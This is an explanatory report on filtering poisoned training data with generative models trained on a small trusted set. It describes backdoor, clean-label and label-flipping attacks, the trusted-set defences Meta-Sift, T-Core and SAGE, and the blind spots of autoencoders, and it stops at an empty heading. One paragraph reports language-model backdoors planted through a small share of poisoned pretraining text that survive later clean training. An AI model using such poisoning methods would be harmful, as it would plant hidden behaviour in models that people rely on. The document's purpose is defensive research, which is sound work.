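# Filtering poisoned training data with generative models trained on a small trusted dataset

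## Poisoned training data and the idea of filtering by reconstruction

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Reconstruction filtering is one defence. The defender trains a generative model, which learns to produce data resembling its training data, on a small set of examples believed to be clean. The defender then uses this model to reconstruct every example in a larger, untrusted dataset, discards those that differ too much from their reconstructions, and trains the main model only on the rest.

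A team building a road sign classifier without its own camera cars might ask the public to upload labelled photographs, then add images from the web. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) describes how easily poisoned data can enter this way, since anyone can publish a dataset, search engines index it automatically, and people then harvest it without knowing what it contains. An attacker needs to supply only a small amount. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Carlini and others on LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the collection by buying expired web domains it pointed to, which would have been enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image.

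### What the attacker can do

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. It illustrates all three on a classifier that separates stop signs from speed-limit signs.

An indiscriminate attack lowers the classifier's overall accuracy. The attacker uploads samples that shift the decision boundary, the line between "stop" and "speed limit", until ordinary stop signs fall on the wrong side. The team would probably notice, since the model would do badly on any clean test set.

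A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify chosen inputs, such as the stop sign at one particular junction. The decision boundary shifts around that sign but changes little elsewhere, so test accuracy looks normal.

A backdoor attack teaches a model to react to a pattern, called the trigger, which the attacker can later add to any input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one for US road signs. Starting from a dataset of 8,612 images, they pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of stop signs and changed the labels of those copies to "speed limit". The trained detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data, a difference few people would investigate. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office,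 the detector labeled it "speed limit" with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues considered a dishonest contractor who trains the whole model for a client and therefore has more freedom than someone who can only contribute data. But the backdoor came from the poisoned images, and in their experiments on handwritten digits, it was enough for these to make up 10% of the training set. Cinà and colleagues describe how later researchers extended backdoor attacks to the case where the victim trains the model and only the data comes from outside.

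Language models can be backdoored by poisoning a much smaller share of their training data. *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report published by 凤凰网 in November, says that researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned 0.1% of the text on which they pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters. The backdoor survived even though every later stage of training used only clean data. For 92.7% of test prompts containing the trigger, at least one of 32 answers sampled from the largest model included the attacker's command. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) cites results in which roughly 250 poisoned documents were enough, regardless of the size of the model or the dataset. Since later training on clean data may not remove a backdoor, there is a good case for filtering out poisoned data before training.

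Attacks also differ in what they do to labels. The yellow-square attack is a dirty-label attack because it gives a picture of a stop sign the wrong label, which a careful reviewer could spot. The simplest dirty-label attack, label flipping, changes only the labels.

A clean-label attack alters pictures slightly and keeps their labels correct. In one method, feature collision, the attacker picks a target z, such as the stop sign at the junction, and an ordinary photograph x of a speed-limit sign, then looks for a faint disturbance δ that makes ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(z)‖² as small as possible. Here φ(x) is the list of numbers by which the network represents an image internally. To a person, x + δ is still a speed-limit sign with the right label, but its internal representation is nearly the same as the stop sign's. Training on it therefore teaches the network to label images with that representation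 "speed limit". Inspection by eye is little help. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators examined 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned samples whose labels were intact.

### Data sanitisation and its premise

Data sanitisation means finding suspect samples and removing them before training. Whang and colleagues treat it as an extreme form of data cleaning, in which someone has corrupted the data on purpose. Some definitions, such as that in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026), also include revising a sample instead of removing it.

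An early version came from network security. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues wanted to train intrusion detectors on recorded traffic that already contained attacks. They cut about 500 hours of traffic into slices of three to five hours, trained a small model on each slice, and had the models vote on every packet. A short attack would contaminate only the models trained on its slices, and the other models would outvote them. Average detection rates rose fivefold. The scheme assumes that attacks are brief. Cretu and colleagues acknowledged that an attack lasting the whole recording would defeat it, and proposed sharing information with other sites as a remedy.

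Any such method needs poison to look different from normal data. Cinà and colleagues give the usual argument that it must, because a sample just like the rest of the training set would have no effect on the model. The road-sign classifier, for example, learns nothing new from one more ordinary stop sign labeled "stop". An attacker who wants to change the model must therefore submit something unusual, which the defender can look for.

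The argument is sound, but it doesn't specify how the sample must differ. The defender's detector may not measure the difference that changes the model. For example, the disturbance in a feature-collision attack is tiny in pixels but large in φ. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, calls anomaly detection a first line of defence but adds that clean-label and stealthy backdoor samples can appear statistically normal.

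### Why a separate trusted set

Most earlier filters searched for outliers within the suspect data itself. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, put five of them into a common form. Each computes an anomaly score for a sample, using parameters β that the defender fits to the whole training set, and discards samples whose score reaches a threshold. The scores are:

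- distance from the centre of the sample's class
- distance from that centre along the line joining the two class centres
- the loss of a model trained on everything, meaning how badly the model fits the sample
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour
- the part of the sample that lies outside the main directions of variation in the data.

The last of these methods uses singular value decomposition and is a simple precursor of reconstruction filtering. If the columns of β are the main directions, then ββᵀx is the closest copy of x that can be made by combining those directions, and the score ‖x − ββᵀx‖ is the distance between the sample and its copy. An autoencoder replaces the flat subspace spanned by those directions with a curved one.

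In all five, the defender fits β to clean and poisoned samples together, so the attacker can influence what counts as normal. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle for much the same reason, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) notes that attackers can place poisoned points near one another so that they make each other look normal.

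Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much poisoned data could harm a classifier trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. The attacker could add poisoned samples amounting to 30% of the clean data, and the defender discarded points far from their class centre. When the defender computed the centres from the poisoned data, the attacker could shift them and raise test error to 40%. If the defender knew the true centres instead, none of the attacks they considered raised test error above 4%, and they derived an approximate upper bound of 7% for any attack.

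No real defender knows the true centres, but a small set of samples from a source the attacker cannot reach can be used to estimate them. This comparison is the best argument for using such a set, though it does not settle the matter. On a collection of film reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues raised test error from 12% to 23% with only 3% poison, even against a defender who knew the true centres, because text data has so many irrelevant features in which an attacker can hide poison. A trusted set keeps the attacker from distorting the estimated centres, but distance from those centres may still fail to reveal the poison.

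One drawback, as Han and colleagues point out, is that a set of clean samples shows only what clean data looks like, so a defence built on it has to treat every deviation as suspect, whatever the cause.

### The filter in five steps

For the road-sign team, the whole procedure looks like this:

1. Obtain a trusted set. Staff go out and photograph several hundred signs themselves.
2. Train a generative model on the trusted set and nothing else.
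3. Use that model to reconstruct each image in the untrusted pool, the photographs from strangers.
4. Measure the distance between each image and its reconstruction.
5. Discard the images whose distance exceeds a threshold, and train the classifier on the rest.

Write x for an image, R(x) for its reconstruction, d for the distance and τ for the threshold. The rule is then:

**discard x if d(x, R(x)) > τ**

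The simplest choice of d is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels. R depends only on the trusted set, so strangers' uploads cannot change it. They can still change τ if the team sets τ using the untrusted pool.

Filters commonly use one of three types of generative model for R. An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which makes images from random numbers, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The filter searches for the generator output closest to x. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and the filter adds noise to x and uses the model to remove it.

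*De-Pois* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also starts from a small trusted set, trains GANs and filters the data before the main training run, but it scores each sample with a discriminator rather than by reconstruction.

Filtering by reconstruction relies on the assumptions that poisoned samples reconstruct badly and clean samples reconstruct well. The yellow square example makes both plausible. A model trained only on plain stop signs cannot draw the yellow square, so it fills the patch with red and white, which sharply increases the distance between the image and its reconstruction. The model reconstructs an ordinary stop sign nearly unchanged.

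But d(x, R(x)) measures how much an image differs from those R was trained on, not how harmful it is. A faint clean-label disturbance may barely increase it. A flipped label leaves the image unchanged, so it has no effect on the distance unless R takes the label into account. And if staff took all the trusted photographs in summer, a stop sign under snow differs from them as much as one with a sticker does. The two assumptions can fail separately. Poison that reconstructs well gets into the training set, and clean images that reconstruct badly are removed from it. Cretu and colleagues described the same trade-off for network traffic, where a loose model of normal traffic makes attacks easier to hide and a tight one flags harmless packets.

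### Measuring success

Suppose strangers submit 10,000 photographs, 100 of them poisoned, and the filter flags 90 poisoned photographs and 495 clean ones for removal. Its true positive rate, the share of poisoned samples it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean samples it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned, is still only 90 out of 585, or about 15%, because the dataset contains far more clean photographs than poisoned ones.

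Precision can also make a filter look better than it is. *Witches' Brew* (2020) tested outlier removal against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Of 500 images that the filter removed, 248 were poisoned on average, a precision of almost 50%. But two fifths of the images being filtered were poisoned, so removing 500 at random would have caught 200. The filter found only about 12% of the poisoned images.

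All of these figures depend on where the defender sets τ, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC is useful for comparing distances or models, but it ignores how rare poison is, so the road-sign filter above would usually have an AUROC over 0.9 despite its 15% precision.

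Defenders ultimately care about the attack success rate, which they can measure only after retraining. This is how often the trained model makes the error the attacker intended, such as classifying a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit sign. The true positive rate does not directly determine it, because whether the ten poisoned images that the filter above missed are enough depends on the attack. Researchers also define success differently. The language-model study counts an attack as successful if it works once in 32 tries, a much easier standard to meet than working on a single try.

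Clean accuracy, the retrained model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, should be reported alongside the attack success rate, because a defender can defeat almost any attack by deleting most of the data. Han and colleagues found that a rival defence beat theirs on attack success against backdoors but discarded so much data that the classifier's accuracy fell below 50%. They argue for also reporting how much data is discarded. Many papers report only attack success and clean accuracy. For example, *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025), a defence built on a generative model, reports attack success of at most 1.64% and clean accuracy between 91% and 95%. Clean accuracy is also an average over the test set, so if few of the test photographs show snow, the team could lose every snow-covered sign in its training data and the figure would barely change.

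## The trusted dataset: how large, how clean, how representative

The reconstructing model learns from the trusted set what clean data looks like, so any fault in that set affects every distance the filter computes. A small trusted set is easier to keep clean, but it may not be enough to train a generative model and may leave out whole classes of legitimate data.

### Where trusted data comes from

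The safest trusted data comes from a source the attacker never touched. Besides its own photographs, the road-sign team could use an archive from before it opened uploads to the public, though an old archive will lack newer signs and images from newer cameras. Chen and colleagues, who built the GAN-based filter De-Pois, suggest relying on trustworthy users. This fails if one of them turns malicious or loses control of an account.

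Without a trusted source of clean data, someone has to pick clean samples out of the untrusted pool. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people do this by having each annotator inspect 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, 100 of them poisoned. Annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poison. They did much better when labels were wrong, catching about 92% of the flipped labels and about 89% of the samples in which the attack had changed both image and label. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images.

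At those rates, inspecting 1,000 images that include 100 clean-label poisons would leave about 904 images, 86 of them poisoned. The share of poison would fall from 10% to 9.5%. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people may do better with full-size photographs, which Zeng and colleagues did not test.

### How much is enough

Published methods assume anything from about twenty trusted samples to many thousands. De-Pois by default takes 20% of the training set, which is 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, as Han and colleagues point out. Several other defences need only 100 or 1,000, but they use the clean set for more limited tasks, such as weighting each training sample or repairing a model that already has a backdoor. Their figures are a poor guide to how much data a generative model needs, because they don't have to learn what images look like from the clean set.

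Chen and colleagues tested how small the trusted set could be on CIFAR-10, on a small two-class dataset and on a table of house prices. They report that average accuracy and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell from 90% to 70% as the trusted share fell from 5% to 0.5%. In their more detailed results, however, average accuracy at a 5% share is closer to 83%, and only F1 is about 90%.

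Even these scores overstate how well the filter works. The detailed tests used one poisoned sample for every five clean ones, and the reported accuracy, recall and F1 are most consistent with each other if clean samples count as the positives. A filter that discarded nothing would then score 83% on accuracy and 91% on F1. By these measures, De-Pois with a 5% trusted set does no better than keeping everything, and with a 0.5% set it does worse, if the smallest sets were tested on the same mix. Catching poison raises these scores only a little, so the filter could still be useful, but the results suggest that with a small trusted set it discards a lot of clean data.

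Images need more trusted data than simple tables do. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 76% with 2,500 trusted images to 93% with 15,000. On house prices it stayed between 83% and 84% at every size, which is again about the accuracy of keeping all the data. The number of classes matters too. When Chen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test on CIFAR-100 with the same 20% trusted share, accuracy was 6 points lower on average. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of 10, so each class had only a tenth as many trusted images.

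### What a generative model does with few examples

A generative model trained on few examples tends to memorise them. It reconstructs its training images well but unseen clean images badly, which is a serious problem for a filter that must recognise the unseen ones.

Diffusion models show why. At the core of a diffusion model is a denoiser f, which training adjusts to make the average of ‖x − f(x + z)‖² small, where x is a clean image and z is random noise. For a noisy input y, the best possible f returns the average of all the clean images that could lie behind y, weighted by how likely each one is. If the only images are the n in the training set, and σ is the noise level, this average is

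**f(y) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with each wᵢ proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)**

and the weights add up to 1. A denoiser that fits the trusted set perfectly can therefore return only blends of trusted photographs, and when there is little noise it returns the nearest one. A stranger's perfectly good photograph of a stop sign would come back as one of the team's own stop signs, seen from another angle in another street. The distance would be large, and the filter would amount to a comparison with the nearest trusted photograph.

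With enough data, real networks stop memorizing their training images. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained denoisers on between 1 and 100,000 photographs of faces and tested them on both training faces and new ones. With 1 or 10 photographs, the denoisers did well on the training faces and badly on new ones at every noise level. With up to 100, the models generated near copies of their training images. With 1,000, the generated faces still resembled training faces but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the denoisers did equally well on training and new faces, and two models trained on separate sets of faces generated almost identical images.

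On that scale, the road-sign team's several hundred photographs would fall in or near the memorising range, though road signs may need fewer examples than faces. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, a 2025 paper, cites a finding that the number of samples needed to leave the memorising range grows in proportion to the data's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the images vary. Signs vary little compared with the streets behind them, so cropping tightly around each sign should reduce the number of photographs needed.

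There is less evidence on GANs. Chen and colleagues doubted that an ordinary label-conditioned GAN could produce varied, realistic images from little data, so they added a network that checks whether each generated image matches its label. They evaluated both versions by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary GAN scored 51, their version scored 15, and real images scored 2. The distance measures image quality and doesn't directly test memorisation. Still, if the generator covers only part of the clean data, many clean images will have no close match among its outputs.

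There are several ways to reduce memorisation:

- **Augmentation.** *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) left random mirror-flipping out of its experiments because flipping in effect enlarges the training set, which is what a defender with little data wants. Mirroring would turn "keep right" into "keep left", so the road-sign team would do better with crops and changes of brightness.
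- **A smaller model.** The same paper found that a smaller diffusion network stopped memorising at a smaller dataset size than a larger one.
- **Early stopping.** *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) found that even very large diffusion models generalise for a while before they start to memorise, and it recommends choosing when to stop according to the size of the dataset.
- **Pretraining on public data.** The model learns general image structure from a large public collection, and the trusted set only has to adapt it.

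Early stopping may not help if the trusted dataset is very small. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) cites theory that the training time before memorisation grows in proportion to the number of samples. A model trained on a few hundred photographs might start to memorise them before it can generate a convincing sign.

Pretraining also requires the defender to trust the public data or whoever trained the model on it. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested image encoders, networks that turn images into features, in which an attacker had planted a backdoor before release. In one case, the attack succeeded 98.5% of the time against a classifier built on such an encoder, even though the classifier's own training data was clean. The filter also depends on the generative model being unable to draw a backdoor trigger such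 as a yellow square, and a broadly trained model may be able to draw one.

All these remedies rely on variety the defender already has or can borrow. For example, brightening summer photographs or training a GAN on them does not produce images of snow.

### Poison inside the trusted set

Chen and colleagues also mixed poisoned samples into De-Pois's trusted data. Accuracy and F1 fell by about 10% on average, then changed by less than 5% as the proportion of poisoned samples grew. Performance dropped quickly once poisoned samples made up more than 20% of the trusted set.

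That is mild next to what Zeng and colleagues found for five other defences:

| Defence | Trusted samples | Poisoned among them | With a clean set | With the poisoned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector of poisoned images | 100 | 1 | 99.95% of poison caught | 3.11% caught |
| MNTD, which detects backdoored models | 1,000 | 10 | AUROC 0.999 | AUROC 0.628 |
| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | 1,000 | 8 | 12.6% attack success | 81.8% attack success |
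| Neural Cleanse, used to remove backdoors | 1,000 | 30 | 18.8% attack success | 62.7% attack success |
| MW-Net, which reweights training samples | 100 | 20 wrong labels | 91.2% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |

With a single poisoned image among its 100 trusted ones, the frequency-based detector did far worse than random guessing, which would catch 50%.

Neither De-Pois nor any of these five uses reconstruction to identify poisoned data, so the figures suggest a risk for reconstruction filters but don't estimate its size. A reconstruction filter fails if its model learns to reproduce the trigger, because the model then reconstructs every image with that trigger well. One yellow square among several hundred photographs may be too few to teach the model to reproduce squares on other signs, but twenty might be enough. A team that photographs its own signs avoids the problem, while one that picks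 its trusted set from the pool by eye could easily include twenty.

### Missing classes

De-Pois's image generator needs trusted examples of every class because it generates images for a given label. Chen and colleagues tested this requirement by drawing the trusted set from fewer of CIFAR-10's ten classes, down to five. The filter's accuracy, recall and F1 on 10,000 clean and 10,000 poisoned images from the dataset all fell as the trusted set covered fewer classes.

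SAGE, a method from Han and colleagues, compares each training image with a handful of verified clean ones. It wrongly discarded about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified images came equally from all ten classes. With a random draw, it discarded about 1,500 to 2,200, even in cases where it also caught less poison. Twenty images drawn at random from ten equal classes will on average miss about one class entirely, so a filter has no verified images of that class to use for comparison.

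The lesson should still apply here, even though SAGE does not reconstruct images either, because a generative model that has never seen a "yield" sign will struggle to redraw one. The road-sign team should set a quota for each type of sign before adding more photographs of stop signs. It should also set quotas for conditions such as night, rain and snow, although it will not think of every condition in advance.

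### Sifting a clean set out of the pool

If the whole pool is suspect and inspection by eye is unreliable, the defender can try to extract a trusted set automatically. This is easier than finding every poisoned sample, because the defender needs only a few samples and can leave out anything doubtful.

Zeng and colleagues built Meta-Sift to select clean samples from a poisoned dataset. It assumes that poisoned samples are a minority in each class, and that a classifier trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. Ideally, it would try every way of splitting the dataset in two, train a classifier on one part, and choose the split that gives the highest loss on the other. There are too many splits to try, so Meta-Sift trains a small network to give each sample a weight between 0 and 1 based on the classifier's loss on it. It does this several times, scores randomly cropped, rotated,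 flipped and blurred versions of each image, averages the weights, and keeps the top samples in each class.

Meta-Sift was tested on CIFAR-10 under 12 attacks. It selected 1,000 images each time, and none were poisoned. Several older outlier methods did worse than random selection on some of the same attacks. On a German traffic-sign dataset of about 39,000 images, Meta-Sift could select about 2,000 with high precision, even against a clean-label backdoor. The frequency-based detector caught 88.5% of the poison from one backdoor attack when it used a set chosen by Meta-Sift, compared with 89.3% when it used a truly clean set and 45% when it used a set drawn at random from the pool.

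Zeng and colleagues also attacked Meta-Sift with full knowledge of how it works, adding disturbances designed to raise the weights of poisoned samples. Meta-Sift still selected 1,000 clean images. But an attacker who can outnumber the clean samples in a class breaks its main assumption. Even in a large dataset, this can take few uploads if the class is rare. If the pool holds only 30 genuine photographs of a particular sign, 31 poisoned ones are enough.

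Later tests of Meta-Sift were less favourable. Zhang and colleagues found that it let in poison from simple backdoor attacks when the defender trained only the last few layers on top of a ready-made encoder. Han and colleagues used its ranking to find poison instead, discarding the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, and caught at most 105 of 500 poisoned images on average. However, Zeng and colleagues designed Meta-Sift to find clean samples, and a method can do that well while ranking the rest of the pool badly.

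Zhang and colleagues' own method, T-Core, starts with a smaller seed set and expands it. It also assumes that poison is a minority in each class. It passes the pool through a network and records how each layer represents each image. Within each class, it keeps the images that belong to the largest cluster at every layer, then picks the 1% whose nearest neighbours change least from layer to layer. The resulting seed set was free of poison in 212 of 225 tests.

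To expand the seed, T-Core trains a classifier on both the rest of the pool and seed images with deliberately wrong labels. The wrong labels make it harder for the classifier to learn what each class normally looks like, but leave the link between a trigger and its label largely intact. Clean images therefore end up with the highest losses. T-Core adds those images to the trusted set and repeats the process.

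The seed expansion tests covered five datasets and seven attacks, with poison making up 20% of one class. When the trusted set reached 10% of the pool, the worst case was seven poisoned images among 7,325. On the German traffic signs, it was at most one among 3,920. At 20% of the pool, which Zhang and colleagues adopted as their default, the worst case was 22 among 14,651. Expanding the set much further is unwise, because at 50% the trusted set for the smallest dataset contained 82 of its 125 poisoned images, more than a random half of the pool would.

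Seed expansion is attractive for reconstruction filtering because it can produce several thousand nearly clean images, enough to be worth training a generative model on. However, those images may be unrepresentative. T-Core chooses its seed from the most typical images in each class, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift also favours consistent ones, so unusual images such as snow-covered signs are unlikely to be selected. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Like Oil and Water* that defences which remove outliers remove minority samples along with the poison. Choosing a trusted set by typicality could build the same bias into the reconstructing model.

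SAGE takes a different approach and asks for known poison as well as known clean data. By default it uses 20 clean images from CIFAR-10, two per class, and two poisoned ones, all verified by an expert. Its feature extractor learns from a separate public dataset, so SAGE never has to train on these 22 images. It gives each remaining image i the score

**gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)**

where j runs over the verified images, gⱼ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the features of images i and j. Here τ is not a distance threshold but a learned number that controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE discards an image if its score is at least 0.5.

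Against three clean-label attacks without triggers, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 while discarding fewer than 1,000 images in total. Attack success fell to 5% or less. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger dataset with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, though attack success still fell from 30% to 10%. Clean-label backdoors were harder to stop and still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time after filtering.

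SAGE assumes that the expert's verdicts are right and that the two known poisons resemble the unknown ones. An attacker could make the poisoned samples more varied, which Han and colleagues have not tested. The defender also has to find the two poisoned images. If 1% of the pool is poisoned, an expert would have to check about 200 random images and recognise the poisoned ones, which the annotators in Zeng and colleagues' test mostly missed.

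In reconstruction filtering, the defender can also use verified poison to test the finished filter, by checking whether it reconstructs the poison badly. The poison must stay out of the generative model's training data.

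## Autoencoders and variational autoencoders as filters

The simplest model a defender can train on the trusted set is an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code.

### How an autoencoder reconstructs an image

Suppose the road-sign team crops each photograph to 32 by 32 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, an image x is a list of 3,072 numbers. The autoencoder processes it as follows:

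1. The encoder g compresses x into a code z = g(x) of, say, 16 numbers. The layer that holds the code is the bottleneck.
2. The decoder h expands the code into 3,072 numbers again, which gives the reconstruction R(x) = h(g(x)).
3. The mean squared error compares the image with its reconstruction: **L(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − R(x)ⱼ)²**, where n is 3,072.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together until the average of L over the trusted set is small. Sixteen numbers cannot describe every possible image, so the code comes to record how trusted signs differ, such as in type, angle and brightness, while the decoder's weights store what they have in common. If no code represents a yellow square, the decoder leaves the square out. The team then freezes the network and uses L as the distance for every image in the pool, much as *AutoDetect* (2025) does to find adversarial patches in photographs.

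A variational autoencoder (VAE) gives each image a distribution over codes instead of a single code. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ. The network draws a code at random from these normal distributions and decodes it. The training loss has two parts:

**loss = ‖x − R(x)‖² + λ · ½ Σₖ (μₖ² + σₖ² − 1 − ln σₖ²)**

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the image's distribution is from a standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The defender sets its weight, λ. This penalty is zero when every image has the standard normal distribution, but then the code contains no information about the image. Recording a detail precisely requires a small σₖ or a μₖ far from 0, and both raise the penalty. The penalty therefore limits how much information even a long code can hold. It also keeps the codes close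 together, so a random draw from the standard normal usually decodes to a plausible image.

As a filter, a VAE is not clearly better than a plain autoencoder. *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective* (Cai, Chen and Cheng, 2024) compared the two on four collections of medical scans, and their AUROCs differed by at most 0.02 on each.

The penalty can also make the VAE lose fine detail. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE on sharp photographs and found that it reconstructed heavily blurred ones with almost nine times less squared error. Its AUROC for detecting blur averaged 0.13, so it usually rated blurred images as more normal than sharp ones. A filter using that VAE would therefore tend to discard the sharpest photographs first. A plain autoencoder scored 0.57, slightly better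 than guessing.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) uses a VAE to check signals sent between devices. It explains that bursts of ordinary transmission noise raise the reconstruction error, which makes harmless samples look like attacks.

### How wide the bottleneck should be

If the code is too short to distinguish one clean sign from another, the decoder returns something like an average sign, and clean images reconstruct badly along with poisoned ones. If the code is too long, it can also encode the yellow square. *Anomaly Detection in Automated Fibre Placement* (2023), a study of manufacturing defects, found both problems. With a code of 2 numbers, the autoencoder reconstructed nothing well, and with 128 it reconstructed normal and defective samples alike. A code of 16 worked best.

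The best length depends on the data. Cai and colleagues trained autoencoders on normal scans only and measured how well the reconstruction error picked out abnormal ones. These are some of their AUROCs:

| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays (RSNA) | Chest X-rays (VinDr-CXR) | Brain scans (Brain Tumor) | Brain scans (BraTS2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
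| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

A code length of 4 was best for the X-rays but much too short for the Brain Tumor scans. Cai and colleagues explain this with information theory. Ideally, the code carries all the information in a normal image and nothing more, so more varied normal images need a longer code. The network can use any extra capacity to reconstruct abnormalities it has never seen.

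A wide bottleneck does not necessarily lead to perfect copying, though. Cai and colleagues prove that their type of autoencoder cannot copy everything if the code is less than half as long as the layer before it. Even above that length, abnormal scans had larger errors than normal ones. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) reports that autoencoders with no bottleneck can detect anomalies reasonably well. Widening the code usually shrinks the gap in error between clean and anomalous samples without closing it.

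A defender's main difficulty is finding the right code length. Cai and colleagues could find it because they had labelled abnormal scans to test on. With only clean images, a defender can tell when a code is too short but not when it is too long, since longer codes generally reconstruct clean images better. The road-sign team could test different lengths on poison it has already identified, but a length that works for yellow squares may be too long for a fainter trigger. Diffusion models have a similar setting, the amount of noise, which the defender can change without retraining.

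### Points far from the data with no error

Even an autoencoder with a bottleneck of the right width can miss some poisoned samples. Suppose every clean sample is a point (a, a), with a between 0 and 10. One number is enough to encode each sample. The encoder averages the two coordinates, and the decoder outputs that average twice.

The autoencoder encodes (1, 2) as 1.5 and reconstructs it as (1.5, 1.5), with a mean squared error of (0.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.25. It encodes (100, 100) as 100 and reconstructs it exactly, with an error of 0. A filter with a threshold of 0.1 would discard (1, 2), which is close to the clean data, and keep (100, 100), which is far from it. This happens because the error only measures how far a point lies from the line, and the line extends far beyond the clean data.

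Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder trained to its optimum has this flaw. Such an autoencoder reconstructs x as ββᵀx, just like the singular value filter that Koh and colleagues tested. The columns of β, the main directions of variation, are perpendicular and have length 1, so βᵀβ is the identity matrix. Take any combination of the directions, x = βc. Then

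**ββᵀx = ββᵀβc = βc = x**

and the error is zero, however large the numbers in c are. By starting at the edge of the clean data and moving outward along these directions, one can get as far from every clean sample as one likes.

Many nonlinear autoencoders behave linearly far from their training data. Most use ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough from the data, moving farther away switches no more units on or off, so the network acts like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on artificial two-dimensional data and mapped the reconstruction error across the plane. Well-reconstructed regions stretched far beyond the data, and in one case the error there was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. When the data formed two clusters, the autoencoders also reconstructed a region between them well.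 Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, largely prevented good reconstruction far from the data but not between clusters.

They found the same failure with images. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, decoded points from across the code space, and fed the resulting images back into the autoencoder. One image that looked like none of the three digits had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed real digit had an error of 8.47. An autoencoder trained on 0s and 1s reconstructed a blend of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the best-reconstructed real digit.

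These experiments show that the filter can fail badly, but not how often it does. Bouman and Heskes searched for images that reconstruct well and did not check whether such images could also poison a classifier. Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the autoencoder for 4s, 5s and 7s and tested it on the other digits, where it reached an AUROC of 0.866, which is imperfect but still useful. In a version with a longer code, 8s had large reconstruction errors but 1s had small ones. They attribute the small errors to 1s lying close to the range that the three training digits span.

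Failures also occur without anyone looking for them. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (2025) describes a largely unsuccessful attempt to recognise unfamiliar movements by their reconstruction error. It probably failed because many of the unfamiliar recordings were of people standing still, which is very easy to reconstruct. A photograph of a blank wall might get past the road-sign filter for the same reason.

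An autoencoder filter can miss anomalies that it reconstructs well, and this failure is hard to guard against because it comes and goes. Bouman and Heskes found that it depended on the choice of digits and on the random starting weights. Regions where anomalies reconstructed well could disappear after one pass through the training data and return after the next. Good results on clean images therefore don't show that a filter is safe. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the trained network for anomalies that reconstruct well. A grid search is enough for a two-number code, but they suggest gradient descent for longer codes.

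### Proposed remedies

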